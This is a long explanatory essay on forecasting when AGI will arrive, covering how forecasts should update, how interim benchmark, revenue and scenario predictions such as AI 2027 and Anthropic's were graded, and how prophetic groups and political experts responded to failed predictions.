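Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the reasoning of witch trials in 1631. An accused woman who seemed afraid was judged guilty, and so was one who seemed calm, since witches were said to pretend to be innocent. A forecaster reasons the same way if she takes rapid progress as a sign that AGI is near and slow progress as the lull before a breakthrough. She can raise her probability of AGI by 2030 after rapid progress only if she would lower it after slow progress.

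However, the rule fixes only the average. The forecaster in the table gave 28% to AGI by the end of 2030. She puts a 4% chance on AGI arriving in 2027, which would raise her estimate to 100%, and a 96% chance on it not arriving that year, which would lower her estimate to 25%. The average is 0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 25%, or 28%. She will almost certainly lower her estimate, but she should not lower it in advance.

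Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, criticises the common view that a rational forecast should move up and down at random. He quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky mocks people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis replies that estimates for questions of the form "will this happen by that date?" should drift downwards as the deadline approaches, just as a financial option loses value as it nears expiry. He accepts that steady drift can also come from updating too slowly, but thinks that only a record over many questions can tell the two causes apart.

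The rule limits how far forecasters can expect their probabilities to move. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise the average of their future probabilities would exceed the present one. The same limit applies to the probability that something *won't* happen. For the date-setter's confidence in AGI by 2030 to drop from 98% to 50%, the 2% he left for its absence would have to grow 25-fold, so he should think such a drop has at most a 4% chance of happening. If he keeps having drops this large, he was probably overconfident.

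The principle can be used to check a forecaster's successive probabilities for "AGI by 2030", but not her successive median dates. The doubter with two models has a median of 7.8 years. She thinks there is a 44% chance that AGI will arrive within six years, in which case she will know the date. Otherwise, her median after six years will be about 25 years from today. The average of these outcomes, using the actual date if AGI has arrived, is about 15 years, nearly twice her current median. She can't correct for this by giving 15 as her median now, because half of her probability lies before 7.8. The *mean* date would equal its expected future value, but any chance that AGI never arrives makes the mean infinite.

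### Separating the calendar from the news

While waiting, a forecaster also learns about new models, experiments and investment. To separate the effect of this news from the effect of time passing, she can take her old probability distribution, remove the years that have passed, rescale the rest to total 100%, and compare the result with her new forecast. Any difference comes from something other than the passage of time.

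Suppose the forecaster in the table announces at the end of 2030 that her median has moved from the end of 2034 to the end of 2036. Waiting alone would have moved it to mid-2040, so something she learned in those four years brought it forward by about three and a half years. Her news was therefore encouraging on balance, though a newspaper might report that she has become more sceptical. Keeping her original date would have required even more encouraging news. This comparison needs the whole of her old distribution, which is a good reason for forecasters to publish one.

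Lewis argues that when a forecast is lopsided, its average will usually move towards the most likely outcome as information comes in, and will occasionally jump far into the tail. If we leave out "never", the average date in the table is about 2044, and roughly three-quarters of the probability lies on earlier dates. Informative news would therefore probably move that average earlier, while the passage of time alone would move it later.

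Sometimes a forecaster revises an estimate to correct a mistake, not because time has passed or news has arrived. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith gave a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2070 and 65% to the development of advanced AI that could cause one. He later noticed that these figures made him about 92% confident that people would be safe if such systems existed, and he did not expect to feel that confident when he met one. He soon more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought such an increase less than 50% likely, and he was unsure whether new evidence justified it or he had been wrong before. He advises people in that position to admit the mistake and move to the better number, even if the change makes their earlier self look like a poor Bayesian. A forecaster who does this with an AGI date should say so, since otherwise readers will assume that she has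 learned something new about AI.

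## Do shorter-range predictions provide an earlier test?

Forecasters can compare their AGI forecasts before AGI arrives by making interim predictions, which are shorter-range forecasts that follow from the same view of AI progress. They might predict the best model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) at the end of next year, or how much revenue AI companies will have by then.

Suppose someone who expects fast progress gives each of several interim predictions a 70% chance of coming true, and someone who expects slow progress gives each 40%. If the fast view is right, each result favours it by about 0.27 bits on average, so about sixteen results would give odds of 20 to 1. They could all come in within a year. But this calculation assumes that the results are independent. One strong new model can raise every score at once, and if all the scores move together, sixteen results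 provide little more evidence than one. The two people must also disagree about the predictions. If both give every prediction a 60% chance, the results can't favour either view.

### How close were the forecasts for 2025?

Around the end of 2024, a project called AI Digest asked its readers to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, analysed the results. Most of the forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. As a group they expected fast progress, and half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

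| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults to fix | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
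| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It was furthest off on Cybench, partly because some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified is hard to interpret, because OpenAI has since reported that many of the benchmark's hardest problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

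Forecasters did much worse on revenue, partly because the survey gave them OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of December. Many of them also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting total of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. By the logarithmic score, those forecasts lost 3.1 bits, slightly more than the 3 bits that answering 50% each time would have lost. Most of the loss came from the weapons question, where forecasters had not expected models to give much practical help to people with only basic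 training. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but the contrast with the benchmark forecasts is large.

### Where experts and superforecasters went wrong

People who follow AI less closely have mostly underestimated it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do.

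| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

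Both groups found these outcomes unlikely. The experts gave them an average probability of 24.6%, and the other group gave them 9.7%. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities across the four outcomes gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That exaggerates the evidence, because all four results came from the same improvement in language models.

The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also hugely overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend.

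A later panel from the same institute made the same mistake about AI. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The panel was wrong by about three problems, which is a real miss but a smaller one than it appears in percentages.

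Forecasts about longer tasks followed the same pattern. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "80% time horizon", the length of software task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

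Public predictions made outside surveys tend to err in the other direction. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the researcher Jessica Taylor graded a selection of claims about that year and found that most had overestimated AI. One person had given a 60% chance to an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Another expected an AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Taylor warns that her sample favours people who expect dramatic change, a bias that also affected the older collections of AGI dates. Sceptics did not always do better. Taylor herself predicted in 2023 that models would still fail at a certain kind of simple word puzzle, and she marked herself wrong. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four of the tasks in his bet by the end of 2025.

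### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many checkable figures in *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they converted each result into a pace, where 100% means progress matched the scenario and 50% means it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%.

- They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.
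- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the scenario.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace implied by their forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

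The last item shows how much discretion the graders had. Readers in 2025 could see only the published graph, so 66% is the fairer mark for the forecast as published, and 104% is more useful for judging the model behind it. The overall figure also depends on the method. The graders averaged the results within each category, then across categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a pace of 75%. They didn't do this because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they think is a weaker sign of progress than what AI systems can do.

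Their worst mark, 17%, was for "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to software research. Replying to a reader on the AI blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the mark was low mainly because they had since cut their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. The grader added that growth in uplift from that point had been much less disappointing.

The authors converted the pace into dates by stretching the scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing people during 2027. The start of that year was about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the transition would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

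In mid-2026 they graded the scenario again and put progress at 70–90% of its predicted pace. Progress may have sped up, but they had also dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the two grades are not directly comparable. Their biggest numerical miss was public concern about AI, which had hardly moved in the survey they had chosen. They also thought that China had probably not yet merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario.

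Progress has been slower than in the scenario, but it may have been faster than the scenario's authors thought most likely. 80,000 Hours (2026) notes that when they published it, they expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in the story. The story has one in March 2027, 23 months after publication, so they expected one after about 41 months. At a steady rate, that would be 56% of the scenario's pace, and all their published grades are higher. This comparison is rough, because it assumes that events will follow the scenario's path and differ only in speed. The authors doubted that the data available by the end of 2026 would settle whether AI will begin its rapid self-improvement in 2027.

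### What AI companies said would happen

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code, but he did not say whose code either prediction covered.

If he meant everyone's code, he was wrong. Six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI had generated about 40% of all code, and only 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but some of the developers the outlet interviewed were also doubtful.

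Amodei maintained that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic, calling it "absolutely true" in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. When Benioff asked whether this meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He estimated that by October 2025 AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects, and 90% on only a minority of teams. He interpreted Amodei's prediction as giving a 65% chance of success within six months, and estimated that his own forecast would have scored a little over one bit better.

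By early 2026, the claim looked better. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, had put AI's share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%". In March, twelve months after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), which had saved the prediction expecting to mock it, judged Amodei not exactly right but wrong mainly because his remarks were too simple. Anthropic's later figure was more modest. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude had written over 80% of the company's merged code in May. AI's share of code at Anthropic had therefore moved in the direction Amodei predicted, but not by his date. Greenblatt had expected the 90% to take 9 to 15 months.

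Even a correct forecast of this kind would be a poor guide to AGI. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, so AI's share of the lines of code can rise much faster than the amount of useful work. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code.

Anthropic has made a much larger claim. In March 2025 it told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt wrote down in late 2025 what would show the claim to be false. He thinks powerful AI should be able to do three things:

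- carry out virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people do it now;
- do virtually all the remote scientific research in any given company or laboratory, in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI systems obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as clearly false. He gave it a 6% chance and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. A failed prediction would therefore favour his forecast by only 1.9 to 1, while a successful one would favour Anthropic's by about 8 to 1.

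Greenblatt wanted to test Anthropic's forecast before 2027. Anthropic had published few dated predictions for early 2026, so he worked out what should happen along the way if the forecast was right. He compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
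| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks, and nearly all that take a day or two |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given here | Virtually all AI research and development |

Anthropic has not adopted these milestones, so missing one counts against the company only if Greenblatt's reconstruction is fair. METR's May 2026 result gives a partial check. Greenblatt had extended METR's trend to predict an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos reached it seven months early. But three hours is far short of the day or two in his June milestone, and he expected models to do worse on a company's own work than on METR's tasks. Progress was therefore faster than the trend on which he had based his doubts, but much slower than he thought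 Anthropic's forecast required.

The speed-up is harder to check because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, which would put the company ahead of the June milestone. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of only about two times. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

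### A yearly scorecard and a bet on the end of the world

Some predictions that run for decades can still be checked regularly. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. He gave each item an earliest year, a latest year, or "not in my lifetime". He predicted, for example, that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048. Brooks first graded the list in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) and has returned to it every January since.

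A sceptic's prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date can fail on any day before that date, so the passing years test Brooks's predictions. Keeping them in one list also stops him from forgetting his mistakes. But he scores them himself. He predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counted this as correct because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, became famous in 2023. A stricter judge could object that transformers are a kind of deep learning.

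In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI with the wrong goals would not end the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky could not collect winnings after the end of the world, so Caplan paid him $100 in advance. If Caplan is right, Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain only if he thinks such a catastrophe has more than a 50% chance. If he could invest the money at 2% a year above inflation, the threshold would fall to about 35%. He might also simply want a loan, since the terms amount to borrowing at 5.5% a year above inflation.

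The bet is a weak test of when AGI will arrive. Caplan would win if AGI came in 2028 and did no harm, or if it did not come at all. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is at least about what a machine can do. Caplan's bet also has no intermediate stages, so only the catastrophe itself could settle it before 2030.

### Would accurate benchmark forecasts say anything about AGI?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) doubt that skill at short-range questions carries over to forecasting AGI. They argue that someone may be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on a named test next year and badly calibrated on when AGI will come. Language models, which they directed and checked, did most of the work on the report, written for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

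The graded forecasts give this objection some support. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-range risks. That result concerns risk rather than timing, but Epoch AI found something similar for AGI dates. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks, but their predictions for 2025 were about as accurate as those of forecasters with longer timelines. The small difference favoured the longer timelines and could easily have been chance.

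People can also agree on the scores and disagree about what they mean. This is part of the disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away and puts less weight on benchmarks as a sign of progress towards it. The tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Test questions can also leak into models' training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it had already seen them.

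The best answer to this objection is to forecast the things on which the views differ. If the dispute is over whether high scores lead to useful work, forecasters should predict revenue, time saved and the share of AI research that machines do. The evidence from 2025 on these measures was mixed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines expected, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expected. Epoch AI largely agreed, except that revenue had grown faster than even enthusiastic forecasters predicted. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but they might pay for a helpful assistant that is nowhere near AGI.

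An interim result can also test a step in someone's argument. In early 2025, many people in the industry hoped that models trained on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, would become good at messier jobs such as booking a flight. According to 80,000 Hours, this mostly did not happen. A senior employee at one AI company said this had lengthened his timeline because it closed off one way AI might have improved unexpectedly fast. He would have learned less from a benchmark score, since his reasoning did not depend on any particular score.

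How much interim evidence matters also depends on how someone expects AGI to arrive. Anyone who expects steady progress to AGI in 2027 has to expect impressive milestones in 2026, and should lose confidence if they do not appear. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea can accept almost any benchmark results in the meantime, because the idea might come next year or in thirty years. Accurate interim forecasts can help show that a trend is continuing, but not that it leads to AGI.

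Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and when it does more than half of AI research. The best evidence of AI's share of that research is in AI companies' internal records of productivity and code, which outsiders cannot see. Most of what the public knows about this comes from researchers at those companies, who have an incentive to emphasise how much AI contributes.

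## How do prophetic groups and expert forecasters respond to missed predictions?

A forecaster who makes interim predictions will miss some of them and have to decide what each miss means. Researchers have studied how people make that decision in religious groups whose date for the end of the world had passed, and among political analysts whose forecasts had been wrong. The most famous study of a religious group concluded that a failed prophecy strengthened its members' belief. Many people still think this is the usual reaction, although most of the study's evidence has been discredited.

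### Dorothy Martin's flood

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a suburb of Chicago, believed that beings from other planets were writing messages through her hand, warning that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December and promising that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Three social psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, heard of the prediction and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

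*When Prophecy Fails*, their 1956 book, reports that the group made little effort to win converts before the flood date and turned most reporters away. On the night of 20 December, believers waited at Martin's house for a saucer to pick them up. They had taken the metal off their clothes and rehearsed a password for boarding, but nobody came. Early the next morning, Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The believers then contacted the newspapers themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hope for the saucers again.

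Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with experience. A follower who had lost his job over the prophecy believed the messages but could see that there was no flood. Giving up the messages would have ended the conflict, but then he would have lost his job for nothing. The new message let him accept that no flood had come and still keep his faith. Winning converts helped too, because a belief seems more reasonable when more people share it.

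The three psychologists expected this reaction only from people who hold a belief with deep conviction, have acted on it in a way that is hard to undo, and have support from other believers. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believer must recognise that this has happened. These five conditions fit a person who is certain of a date much better than a forecaster who gives a probability distribution.

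### What the researchers' notes contain

The book's argument depends on there being little recruiting before the date and a lot after it. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a newly unsealed box, to argue that recruiting did not follow this pattern.

Martin had been trying to spread her message for months. In the spring of 1954 she recorded several messages instructing her to tell the world and look for followers. In August Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, none of them printed his letter, but the magazine *Roundhouse* published it in September and a sequel in October. The researchers' own notes describe Laughead and others pressing five visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the 144,000 whom the aliens would save.

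The book also classified similar events differently depending on their date. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and on 18 December she spent an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant. The psychologists counted the salesman's visit as part of the quiet period and the sergeant's as an example of the new eagerness to convert people.

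Riecken also helped cause the events he had come to observe. Martin believed he had a special spiritual rank and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, she offered an explanation, and Riecken mocked it and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him. Riecken confessed to doubts and begged for help, and Laughead answered that he had given up just about everything and could not afford to doubt. Writers on failed prophecy have quoted that speech as a pure case of dissonance. Riecken then went back inside and declared his doubts gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write. She then produced the message about the cancelled flood.

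The group did not last. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and no leadership. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She kept channelling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and after her death her followers compiled 24 books of her teachings. Kelly found nothing in them that defends the flood prediction or the message that cancelled it.

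*When Prophecy Fails* itself hints at this. It describes only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, as heavily committed, and it mentions several who left during the long wait. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger wrote of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

### Did Martin change her mind?

Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors misled their readers on purpose. The notes show that the authors knew about the early recruiting and played it down, but not what the three men privately thought of their theory by 1956, which Kelly says is unknown.

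Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, thinks that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the flood failed to come, and he does not think that the study's flaws weaken the idea of dissonance much. The case that the group fully recanted is also weaker than it looks, because one member later suggested that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted. Kelly attributes the remark to Laughead and The Debrief attributes it to Martin, but either way, the speaker was reinterpreting the prophecy rather than admitting that it was wrong.

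The disagreement is partly about which belief to track. By Kelly's standard, only Martin's specific prophecy counts, and she gave it up. Gulyas is asking about the wider view from which she derived it, and she kept that. The flood's failure should have weakened both. Suppose a follower was 90% sure that the messages were genuine, and thought that genuine messages about a flood would be right 95% of the time. If the messages were not genuine, there would almost certainly be no flood. After a dry 21 December, Bayes' rule gives

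0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.31

so the follower should be only 31% sure that the messages were genuine. Someone who drops the date but remains 90% sure of the messages has learned much too little. Martin did learn to avoid the risk. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, whatever messages she received.

### Dissonance in the laboratory

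Dissonance theory does not depend on one group in Illinois. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (QOSHE, 2026), a reply co-written by the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones, points out that psychologists have since run thousands of experiments on it. The reply also argues that the theory never predicted that believers would intensify their beliefs after every failure or hold them forever. In a 1975 experiment, Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who accepted it as true later professed a *stronger* belief in his divinity.

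In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication of a different experiment, run in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. They asked students to write an essay in favour of raising tuition fees at their own university, which most students oppose. According to the theory, students who write the essay freely feel a conflict between their beliefs and their actions, and reduce it by becoming more favourable to higher fees. Students told to write it have an excuse, so their views should change less. Students who wrote the essay did move towards its position, but those who had a choice moved no further than those who had little choice.

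Defenders of the theory reply that even the students told to write the essay felt fairly free to refuse, so the comparison was weak. Two other groups of researchers reanalysed the data and found that the freer students felt, the more their attitudes changed. The causation could run the other way, since a student who has come to support higher fees may remember the essay as her own choice. QOSHE adds that the replication was based on a 1983 article that reported two studies, only one of which worked.

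The laboratory evidence supports the claim that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done, but it does not show whether dissonance is the reason. It is of little use for understanding how people respond to missed dates, because nobody in the essay experiment had made a prediction.

### Groups that last and beliefs that don't

Sociologists have usually asked whether a group survives a failed prophecy, while Festinger asked what its members believe afterward. The answers can differ because people may stay in a church for their friends after they stop believing in the date, or keep believing after the church closes.

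In an early attempt to repeat Festinger's finding, J. A. Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a group of American Pentecostals who had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear disaster. They reported in 1962 that the members came out with their faith intact, saying that God had been testing them, but did not try to convert anyone. Hardyck and Braden suggested that believers might recruit only when outsiders ridicule them or when they lack support inside the group. Kelly, however, describes the study as finding neither lasting conviction nor recruiting. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, lists the group as having survived "quite well".

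The Millerites, followers of the farmer and lay preacher William Miller, are the classic case of a prophetic movement surviving a missed prediction. Estimates of their numbers range from 50,000 to a million, according to Religion Dispatches' *A Year After the Non-Apocalypse*. Miller first expected Christ's return between March 1843 and March 1844. When that period passed, his followers settled on 22 October 1844, and 2,000 of them climbed a hill in Cincinnati to wait. Many gave up after October. Miller admitted that he had the date wrong but still expected Christ soon. A small group decided that the date was right but that Christ, instead of returning, had begun a new stage of his work in heaven, unseen from earth. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members, grew out of that group.

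| Group and date | What happened to the group | What happened to the belief | Recruiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millerites, 1844 | Split; some branches became lasting churches | Many gave up the date, and a minority gave it a new meaning | Small at first, later worldwide |
| Martin's followers, 1954 | Broke up within weeks | They dropped the prophecy; Martin and the Laugheads kept their belief in aliens | A few days of calls to the press |
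| Hardyck and Braden's Pentecostals | Survived | Largely kept, though Kelly disputes this | None |
| A Baha'i sect in Montana, 1980 | Lost members but kept going | Weakened | Enthusiasm fell |
| Jehovah's Witnesses, several dates | Survived | Varied | Fell |

The Montana sect, led by the chiropractor Leland Jensen, waited in fallout shelters on 29 April 1980. Balch, Mahnke and colleagues spent that night with members and then followed the sect for years. In 1986 it expected Halley's comet to hit the earth, and most of its failed prophecies came between 1990 and 1995. A group can evidently lose members and conviction after one missed prediction and still make more.

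The sociologist of religion J. Gordon Melton thought that religious groups normally survive a missed prediction. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, he argued that a group never rests on a single prediction, and that from inside the group "prophecy seldom fails". When a date passes, members decide that the event took place on a spiritual level and renew their ties to each other.

Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that scholars mostly see the groups that survive. Suppose 100 groups set a date and 80 dissolve when it passes. If researchers later find all 20 survivors but only one in ten of the rest, 71% of their 28 cases will be survivors. Collections of failed AI forecasts have a similar bias. Kelly also checked the cases cited as evidence that groups survive. Of Melton's five, two groups disintegrated at once, one lost most of its members and the fate of another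 is unknown. He reads the published cases as showing that dissolution is the most common result.

Kelly found that groups fare better if they take their date from a source that many people already accept, such as the Bible. A Millerite could conclude that Miller had misread Daniel and go on trusting Daniel. Martin's followers had no separate text to keep trusting, because she wrote the messages herself.

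### Five dollars now or five hundred later

These studies all rely on what believers said, and people may exaggerate their faith in front of friends or researchers. In 2011 a team of economists found a way to check whether believers were sincere. Harold Camping, who ran the Christian network Family Radio, had announced that God would take the faithful up to heaven on 21 May and destroy the world on 21 October. He had already missed a date in September 1994, according to the Independent Institute.

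Shortly before 21 May, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of Camping's followers a choice between $5 straight away and a larger sum, up to $500, a few weeks after the date (*The economics of faith*, 2016). They offered the same choice to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but had no date for it. Almost all of Camping's followers took the $5, while most of the Adventists were willing to wait for a modest premium.

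A follower offered $5 now or $500 after 21 May should wait if she gives the prophecy more than a 1% chance of being wrong, since 1% of $500 is $5. This assumes she thinks money will be useless to her after that date if the prophecy is right. If she takes the $5, she is therefore at least 99% certain, allowing for impatience. The choice rewards honesty, as a proper scoring rule does, because someone who only pretended to be certain would give up $495.

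Augenblick and colleagues also tested whether people choose their faith partly for the comfort it gives. If so, some people should hold a belief less firmly when it costs them more money. They found no such effect and concluded that the beliefs were extreme and sincere. Their sample was only a few dozen people, and sums of this size may not tempt someone who has already left a job. But the experiment does rule out the idea that followers were merely going along with Camping in public.

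The experiment measured belief before the date. A reporter for Religion Dispatches spent time with about a dozen believers before 21 May and kept in touch with those who would still talk to him. An engineer in his twenties, who had given up a job he loved, would not accept even a 0.1% chance of error, saying that predictions can fail and this was not a prediction.

When 21 May began quietly, believers moved the expected time of the event to noon, then 6 p.m., then midnight, then the end of the day in American Samoa. Over the next days, some proposed a delay of three, seven or forty days, each with a biblical precedent. They finally concluded that God had been testing them and had closed the door of salvation to everyone else. This removed any reason to preach, so they stopped recruiting, the opposite of what Festinger would have expected.

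Camping's followers had expected the world's destruction on October 21 all along, so it was reasonable for them to wait for it. But after May they invented a reason why the earthquake and the ascent to heaven had not happened.

By the following year some had left. A father of three had apologised on Facebook in May to the friends he had tried to convert, started believing again as October approached, and afterwards decided that he had been part of a cult. A young musician had stopped reading the Bible. The reporter had the impression that people who had risked less gave up more easily, while those who had risked almost everything looked for a way to keep the prophecy. This pattern fits Festinger's conditions better than Martin's group did, but the evidence comes from a handful of people who agreed to be interviewed.

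The young engineer now maintained that he had never claimed to be certain. He seemed surprised when the reporter read him the transcript. Once the date had passed, he had turned his fixed date into a hedged forecast without noticing.

### Experts who were almost right

Political analysts stake their reputations on their forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting these forecasts in the mid-1980s, and his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports the results. He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and by 2003 he had collected about 82,000 probability estimates from them. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended the current trend.

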